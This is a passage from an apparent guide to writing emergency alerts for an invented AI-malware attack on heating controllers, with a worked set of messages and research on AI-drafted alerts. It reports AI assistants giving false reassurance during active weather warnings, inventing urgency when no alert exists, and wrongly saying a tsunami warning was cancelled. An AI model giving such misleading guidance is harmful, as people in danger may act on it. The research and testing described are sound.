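Language barriers exclude many more people. During the Los Angeles fires, more than 12,000 Asian Americans in four evacuation zones didn't understand the alerts on their phones, according to a University of California study reported in WBHM's *Emergency alerts go out in Spanish and English*. From 12 June 2028, American phone companies must support alert templates in the 13 most common languages after English, and phones will show them in the language the owner has set, according to APCO International's *FCC Advances New Enhancements for Wireless Emergency Alerts*. The templates cover the most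 common and urgent alerts, so an authority shouldn't count on finding one for hijacked thermostats. Until the templates are available, it can translate its own drafts in advance and arrange for foreign-language radio stations to read them out.

People without smartphones are easy to forget because they don't appear in an app's statistics. Recorded calls to landlines reach some of them, but Beltrami County lost that service. Home-care workers and volunteers who deliver meals already visit many of the people most at risk from a cold house, and they can also work the boiler by hand. They can't visit everyone in one night, so the authority should give them a short list of who to see first.

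### AI as a writer of alerts

An officer who has to write for a phone alert, a radio presenter and speakers of eight languages has good reason to want help from a language model. Most emergency agencies forbid staff to use one, but experts think many do anyway, according to *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), published by Grist. Bittle points out that people aren't very good at writing alerts either. Emergency managers tend to use jargon and leave out information they assume the public already knows.

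Bittle also reports that when Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet" of high winds might hit. The manager published the graphic, but it was wrong. Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, said the chatbot had done what the manager wanted. An invented danger is probably harder to spot in a polished map than in a clumsy sentence.

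Research suggests that when a model writes an alert, the instructions need the most checking. *CrisiText* (2025), a dataset by Gonella and colleagues, pairs unfolding crises with suitable warning messages so that researchers can train models to write them. Without official guidelines, the models learned to describe the threat but struggled to tell people accurately what to do. The radiation experiments showed that these instructions are the most important part of an alert. They are also the part for which a model has the least to copy in a cyber incident. Few official instructions exist for hijacked devices, so a model might write a fluent procedure that relies on a reset button the thermostat doesn't have.

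It is safer for people to write and check the instructions beforehand, and for the model to shorten them, simplify them or fit them to each channel. Someone should still compare every version with the original. A model could shorten "Do not unplug the controller unless your boiler has a manual switch" to "Unplug the controller", which is the wrong instruction for anyone whose boiler has no manual switch.

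AI could help most with translation, but an officer who speaks only English can't see its mistakes. In 2021, automatic translation on the Virginia health department's website rendered a statement that the Covid vaccine wasn't compulsory as "not necessary" in Spanish. *CrisiLangs* (2026) explores having a model write the warning directly in the target language instead. Native speakers translated and adapted the example warnings, but machines translated the accompanying event descriptions and guidelines. The approach is promising, but an authority would still want a speaker of each language on call.

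Before buying a translation tool, an officer should ask who has tested it on emergency messages, in which languages, and who is responsible for its errors. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026), a case study of a language-model product in use at an American 911 centre, attributes risky deployments to common misconceptions about the technology combined with gaps in accountability.

People may also trust an alert less if they know that AI wrote it. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that labelling news headlines "AI-generated" made nearly 5,000 British and American participants rate them as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by people. Labelling headlines false had a much larger effect. These results may not carry over to emergency warnings. If a named officer approves every message, the authority can truthfully say who is responsible for it, which probably matters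 more to the public than whether AI wrote the first draft.

### Chatbots as a source of guidance

Whether or not authorities use AI, many people will ask a chatbot what to do. A chatbot can answer at once in the person's own language and help them find a setting on their particular router, which no alert can do. But its answer may be out of date or made up.

In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) tested whether an AI assistant would falsely reassure people during severe weather. He recorded real alerts from the US National Weather Service and replayed 69 cases to an assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the assistant couldn't see the alerts, 26 of its answers (37.7%) described calm conditions or no immediate threat while a warning was in force, though none flatly denied that there was an alert. When it could see the alerts, none of its answers gave false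 reassurance.

Telling the assistant to admit that it couldn't see live alerts didn't solve the problem. It admitted this in 12 cases, but 31 of its answers were still falsely reassuring, up from 26. That increase could easily be chance.

The assistant made the opposite mistake when there were no alerts. With access to the alert service but only basic instructions, it raised some alarm, nearly always minor, in 28 of 32 such cases. Adding one sentence that told it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency reduced this to 10 cases. The finished product's fuller instructions reduced it to zero.

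This was a small study of one model, and Fadurudeen built the assistant and judged all the answers himself. He wrote his final categories after seeing some results. The alerts came from four days in October, and none were for tornadoes or cyberattacks. A newer model may be more careful, but it still couldn't pass on a warning it hadn't received.

AI assistants have also given wrong or outdated answers about real events. After a huge earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast in July 2025, the chatbot Grok reportedly told users that Hawaii's tsunami warning had been cancelled while it was still in force. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, and 20% had major errors of accuracy, including outdated information.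 Those tests are more than a year old and the assistants have improved since, so the percentages are a poor guide to current error rates. Outdated answers remain a particular danger in a cyberattack, because correct advice, such as "disconnect it", may be wrong a day later.

### What authorities can publish for chatbots

Authorities can't control what chatbots tell people, but they can make the right answer easy to find. Many already send alerts in the Common Alerting Protocol, a standard machine-readable format. It has separate fields for the instruction, the issue time, the expiry time, and whether the alert is new, an update or a cancellation. Fadurudeen's assistant received only the headline and a few labels, so developers need to give assistants the instruction as well.

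Another field shows whether an alert is real or a test. Fadurudeen found that all ten tsunami warnings in an early version of his data were tests, and that his assistant's software didn't check for this. A chatbot that treated FEMA's test as a real emergency would have made things worse in the week of the blackout rumours.

The format describes places in detail but has no standard field for a device model. Until it has one, an authority should put the product's name, model numbers and software versions in the text, and publish the same list on a web page as machine-readable text, not as an image. The page's address should stay the same throughout the incident. Each instruction needs a date and time, and the authority should label old instructions "cancelled" instead of deleting them, because copies will remain elsewhere.

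A lack of published instructions also causes problems. Fadurudeen recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". An authority can help by publishing a line such as "No instruction about heating controllers is in force as of 2:10 pm" and keeping the time current.

None of this has much effect if chatbots don't use the page. Before an incident, a national cyber agency could ask the main AI companies to connect their assistants to its alerts. During an incident, a staff member could ask the most popular chatbots the obvious questions every hour, in several languages, starting with "Should I unplug my heating controller?" If the answers are wrong, the agency can tell the companies and warn the public on the radio.

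## A worked set of messages, from first alert to all-clear

The incident, county, companies, figures and messages in this section are invented. The wording is illustrative, and nobody has tested it on the public.

On Tuesday 12 January, with the temperature at −8°C, AI-driven malware starts spreading through Norvane heating controllers in Marlow County, an American county of 200,000 homes. About 10,000 of those homes have a Norvane. The malware turns off the heating in some homes and also infects an older router, the Pellow R1. That evening, the county's emergency office knows very little of this.

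### The first alert: Tuesday, 6:10 pm

By six o'clock, 600 households have reported that their heating has stopped. Norvane's engineers have tried the Boost button, which runs the heating for two hours, on 20 failing controllers, and it worked every time. They can't yet explain the failures or say which boilers will run without a controller. The county sends this to every phone:

> Marlow County Emergency Management, Jan 12, 6:10 PM. NORVANE heating controllers across the county are failing. Some homes have no heat. We do not yet know why. IF YOUR HEAT STOPS, press BOOST on the controller for 2 hours of heat. DO NOT unplug it. NEVER use a grill indoors. Keep generators 20 feet from buildings. Fumes kill. Next update 8 PM on 98.1 FM.

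That is 357 characters with spaces, three under the American limit.

| Part of the alert | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Sender's full name, date and time | People may suspect a forgery, or receive the alert late |
| Norvane controllers are failing across the county | Nineteen homes in twenty have another make and can stop reading |
| Some homes have no heat, cause unknown | People can recognise a cold house, and the county can't yet name a cause |
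| Press Boost | It is one step, and engineers have tried it |
| Do not unplug | Some boilers may not run without the controller |
| Grills and generators | People who lose heat may improvise with something that poisons them |
| Next update | Radio works without the internet, and nobody has to open a link |

The phone alert includes a date so that people can tell if the message is old. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, some phones kept receiving old alerts for days. Los Angeles County (2025) passed on an early explanation that phone masts had stored the messages and sent them when their power returned. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) instead attributes the problem to overloaded networks, missing message identifiers and long alert durations. The county has added a date to its alert templates.

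Marlow County leaves out the words "cyberattack" and "AI" because it has confirmed neither. It also leaves out the web link that Sutton includes in her template, since criminals are likely to send their own links. The instruction to press Boost needs no exceptions, which is a good reason to put it first.

### A weak version of the same alert

> CYBER INCIDENT: Rogue AI is attacking IoT devices in this area. Disconnect all smart devices immediately until further notice. Monitor official channels.

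| Words | Fault |
|---|---|
| No sender | People can't tell whether it is genuine |
| "Cyber incident", "IoT devices" | Few people will connect these with a cold house |
| "Rogue AI" | It is a guess, and it doesn't help anyone decide what to do |
| "in this area" | The danger depends on the make of controller |
| "Disconnect all smart devices" | It could turn off working heating, alarms and phones |
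| "until further notice" | People who disconnect may never receive the notice |
| "Monitor official channels" | It names none |

This version uses only 153 characters, so it had room for more. Real alerts are often this incomplete. Sutton told Congress in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* (2025) that only 8.5% of American phone alerts sent from 2012 to 2022 had all five elements of a complete warning. Longer alerts did better, but most were still incomplete. FEMA training slides put the share with all five elements at 2.9% for 90-character alerts and 21.1% for 360-character ones.

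### The radio and web version: Tuesday, 8 pm

Norvane has now found hostile software in its controllers, and the national cyber agency has found the same software in Pellow R1 routers. Investigators suspect that it uses AI but haven't confirmed it. A presenter reads this bulletin on 98.1 FM, and the county puts the same words on its website:

> This is Marlow County Emergency Management at 8 PM on Tuesday, January 12. Norvane heating controllers are failing across the county, and about 900 homes have lost their heat. Harmful software is causing the failures. We do not know who is behind it. Look for the name Norvane on the control you use to set your heating. If you have another make, leave your heating as it is. If your heat stops, press the Boost button for two hours of heat. You can press it again. Do not unplug the controller, because some boilers will not run without it. If it is smoking,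 get everyone out and call 911. If Boost does not work, go to Marlow High School, which is warm and open all night, or call 555-0142 for a ride. Call 911 for anyone who is cold and becomes confused or very sleepy. The same software is in some old Pellow R1 routers. Leave your router on tonight, because your phone or medical alarm may need it. Never use a grill indoors, and keep generators at least 20 feet from any building. The fumes can kill you. There is no repair to install yet. We will never ask you for money, a code or a download. Please check on anyone nearby who may be cold. Our next update is at 10 PM on 98.1 FM and the county website.

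The extra length lets the county give reasons, describe how to recognise a Norvane, and offer somewhere to go if Boost fails. The message mentions repairs because fake ones will probably appear by morning.

The router advice leaves infected routers on, which lets the malware keep spreading, but the county accepts that for one night to keep people's phones working. The bulletin leaves out the technical flaw and the suspicion about AI. It tells people with another make of controller that the heating advice doesn't apply to them.

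### Why Hawaii took 38 minutes

By 10 pm the county will have to change one of its instructions. The best-documented example of a badly handled correction followed the false missile alert of 13 January 2018, when an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency sent a real alert during a drill. The alert went out at 8:07 am. Within a minute the agency's staff were telling callers it was false, but phones didn't receive the correction until 8:45.

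Staff cancelled the alert after about five minutes, which stopped it reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already read it. The state's official inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that the agency's 20-step checklist, which staff had practised 26 times, had no step for a false alert. The agency's planners had already identified the need for an all-clear message, and Oliveira concluded that having one ready would have prevented the delay in correcting the alert.

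The agency first announced the error at about 8:20 on Twitter, where only its followers would see it directly. Governor David Ige had known since 8:09, but his office's message took another 17 minutes because he didn't know his Twitter password, according to the Star-Advertiser, a Honolulu newspaper. At 8:26 agency staff called FEMA and got no answer. They got through at 8:30, began drafting a correction two minutes later, and took 13 minutes to write and send about fifteen words.

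Accounts differ on why the agency consulted FEMA. Oliveira says it wrongly believed it was required to. In the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), staff say they knew they didn't need permission but wanted advice on which type of message to send. A correction written in advance would have solved either problem.

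Most residents surveyed looked for more information instead of taking shelter, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, although the inspector general describes "widespread panic". DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) recruited the respondents through social media and email for *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, so the survey probably overrepresents people who check their phones. Respondents said they would trust a future tsunami warning more than a future missile warning.

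*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019) analysed 14,530 tweets from that morning. Before the correction, people asked whether the alert was real and described their fear. Afterwards they blamed the agency, often for the delay, and asked how they could trust the next alert. Some also complained that they had never known how to shelter from a missile.

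Hawaii added a ready-made false-alarm message to its software menu within two weeks, and required a second person to approve alerts. The FCC advised sending corrections over the same systems as the original alert (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). The inspector general found that FEMA didn't require alerting software to be able to cancel an alert, and FEMA said it would change its agreements with local authorities. Two years later, FEMA's *Updating and Canceling Alerts* (2020) still cautioned that some software might be unable to cancel alerts, so a county should check its own.

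Los Angeles County did only somewhat better in January 2025. After a software fault sent an evacuation warning to nearly 10 million people, staff cancelled it in under three minutes but took another 20 to send a corrected message.

### Changing an instruction: Tuesday, 10 pm

Norvane and the boiler makers have now tested 12 common gas boilers without a controller. Nine ran normally from their own switches. This matters because Boost lasts only two hours, and a frail person would have to get up several times in the night to press it. The county cancels the first alert, so that phones switched on later don't receive the old advice, and sends a new one of 356 characters:

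> Marlow County Emergency Management, Jan 12, 10 PM. NEW ADVICE on NORVANE heating controllers. We said not to unplug them. Tests show it is safe with some boilers. IF YOUR GAS BOILER HAS ITS OWN ON SWITCH, unplug the controller and switch the boiler on for heat all night. ANY OTHER HEATING: leave it plugged in and press BOOST. Next update 7 AM on 98.1 FM.

The county repeats the old instruction so that people know which one has changed, and gives the reason so that the change doesn't look careless. The exemption depends on a switch that people can see on the boiler. Homes with electric heating keep their controllers because the tests covered only gas. The county leaves out the list of tested boilers, which is on the website, and the generator warning, which hasn't changed.

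Some people won't get this message. FEMA points out that a phone can receive an alert and miss the update, and that radio and television stations don't have to pass on local updates. The county has therefore arranged the broadcast directly with 98.1 FM. Anyone who misses the change can still use Boost, so following the old advice will tire them but keep them warm. This matters when choosing a first instruction, because some people will follow it long after officials have withdrawn it.

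Officials who stick to outdated advice to look consistent will probably lose more trust than they would by updating it. Jessica Burgeno and Susan Joslyn (2020) asked people to use snow forecasts to decide whether to close schools. Forecasts that changed from one day to the next reduced trust, but inaccurate forecasts reduced it further.

How an agency explains a change in advice should also depend on the reason for it. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, compares a well-founded warning to fire insurance, which isn't a mistake to buy just because the house never burns down. Marlow County can fairly say that its first advice was right given what it knew. Hawaii couldn't say that about its missile alert, because there was never any evidence of a missile. An agency in that position should simply admit the error.

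### Denying a forged message: Wednesday, 9:40 am

On Wednesday morning 300 residents report a text in the county's name. It links to a "Norvane repair" that asks for bank details. The county checks that nobody has broken into its own alert system, then sends this, in 337 characters:

> Marlow County Emergency Management, Jan 13, 9:40 AM. Texts offering a NORVANE REPAIR are FAKE. DO NOT open the link or install anything. No repair exists yet. Last night's advice still stands: use BOOST, or your gas boiler's own ON switch. IF YOU GAVE BANK DETAILS, call the number on your card. To check this message, listen to 98.1 FM.

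The county says the text is fake, repeats the real advice, helps anyone who has already been fooled and names a separate place to check. It doesn't reproduce the forged text or its link, because that might lead more people to the site, and it doesn't guess who sent it. Nobody needs an exemption, because ignoring a fake repair does no harm.

The word "yet" prepares people for a real repair. Norvane will install it through the controllers themselves when it is ready, so the county won't have to ask people to do what it has just told them not to do.

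### The all-clear: Friday, 4 pm

Norvane has repaired the controllers that stayed connected. Around 3,000 households have unplugged theirs, and those still contain the malware. Norvane has reconnected 300 infected controllers as a test, and 297 repaired themselves within ten minutes. The county sends 313 characters:

> Marlow County Emergency Management, Jan 15, 4 PM. The NORVANE heating problem is over. You may use your heating as usual. IF YOU UNPLUGGED your controller, plug it in and wait 10 minutes for a green light. IF THERE IS NO GREEN LIGHT, unplug it and call 555-0142. Older PELLOW routers still need replacing. Details are on 98.1 FM.

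At Norvane's failure rate, about 30 households will see no green light, few enough for the helpline to handle. The county sends the message at 4 p.m. so that these households can call before the evening. The good news doesn't apply to owners of old Pellow routers, because Pellow no longer repairs those models.

The county doesn't use the phrase "all clear" or announce that it has cancelled an alert. Walpole, Sutton and Olson (2025), in *Are We Safe Yet?*, showed 815 people in Portland, Oregon, an alert about an earthquake, bomb threat or wildfire. Some then got no follow-up, some read that the alert had expired or been cancelled, and others read that the danger had passed and what they could now do. Both kinds of follow-up reduced fear and anger and made the sender seem more credible. On many measures, telling people that the danger had passed and what they could do worked significantly better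 than telling them the alert had ended. Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2025), in *The Post-Alert Lexicon*, have since written templates of this kind for 45 hazards. The people in the experiment were imagining an emergency, but the county loses nothing by following the advice.

The county also leaves out thanks and news of the investigation. Sutton, Wood and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 residents after a false earthquake alert in Ridgecrest, California, in 2020 for *Public perceptions of U.S. earthquake early warning post-alert messages*. News of an investigation confused the residents, and they mostly disliked praise for people who had acted on the alert. They wanted a plain statement that they were safe.

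An alert's expiry time can't serve as the all-clear. *How will I know when an emergency alert has ended?*, from Canada's Alert Ready, explains that officials estimate the expiry time in advance, so it may pass while the danger continues.

### If the incident goes differently

**The attacker disables Boost.** The county shouldn't tell people to unplug the controller until someone has tested that. It should instead give advice that doesn't depend on the controller: "BOOST has stopped working on some NORVANE controllers. IF YOU HAVE NO HEAT, go to someone nearby who does, or to Marlow High School." The message lists neighbors first because the school can't hold everyone, and most people have a warm house close by, since nineteen homes in twenty have another make of controller.

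**Mobile networks fail.** The 8 pm bulletin becomes the main message, and fire crews take a printed copy to the frailest residents first. "Call 911" becomes "call 911 from a landline, or go to the nearest fire station". Each leaflet needs a date and time, because on Thursday some residents may still have Tuesday's leaflet telling them not to unplug the controller. Old phone alerts could also arrive when the network returns.

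**AI turns out not to be involved.** Suppose investigators announce on Wednesday afternoon that the malware uses AI to adapt to other devices, and the county adds this to its website so that owners of other makes watch for faults. On Thursday the investigators find they were wrong. The county posts: "On Wednesday we said this software uses AI to adapt to other devices. That was wrong. It affects only Norvane controllers and Pellow R1 routers. Our heating advice has not changed." The phone alerts need no correction because none mentioned AI.

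### Testing the drafts beforehand

American agencies have little obligation to do any of this. Sutton told Congress that the monthly test for alerting authorities covers their software and not their writing, so a message containing only the word "test" is enough to pass.

A small trial with members of the public is enough to find the worst faults in a draft message. The county could give the draft to 20 Norvane owners, in their own homes if possible, and watch them look for the Boost button. If one owner in ten would misread the instruction, there is an 88% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The trial should include older people, people reading a translation and people hearing the message on the radio. Comparing two versions takes far more people, about 290 per version to reliably detect a rise in understanding from 70% to 80%.

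Device makers need to test each instruction on real equipment, including equipment they have deliberately infected. Norvane's 20 successes with Boost were encouraging but not conclusive. If the button failed on one controller in ten, engineers would still see 20 successes in a row about 12% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of controllers, they would need about 300 trials without a failure. They could not run that many on a Tuesday evening, but they could easily do so the summer before.

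Clinicians can check the advice about confusion and sleepiness, and say which patients can't wait two hours for heat or can't travel to a school hall. They may also know of equipment in patients' homes that the drafters don't know about. Grid operators need the number of homes, the likely demand and the minute the county plans to send the alert. If 2,000 homes in Marlow each turn on 3 kilowatts of electric heating, they add 6 megawatts of demand, which is small for a national grid but could matter to a local substation.

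The county should rehearse the correction as well as the alert, on a closed system such as FEMA's test laboratory, with somebody timing it. One drill could begin with a false alert already sent, the usual supervisor away and FEMA not answering the phone.
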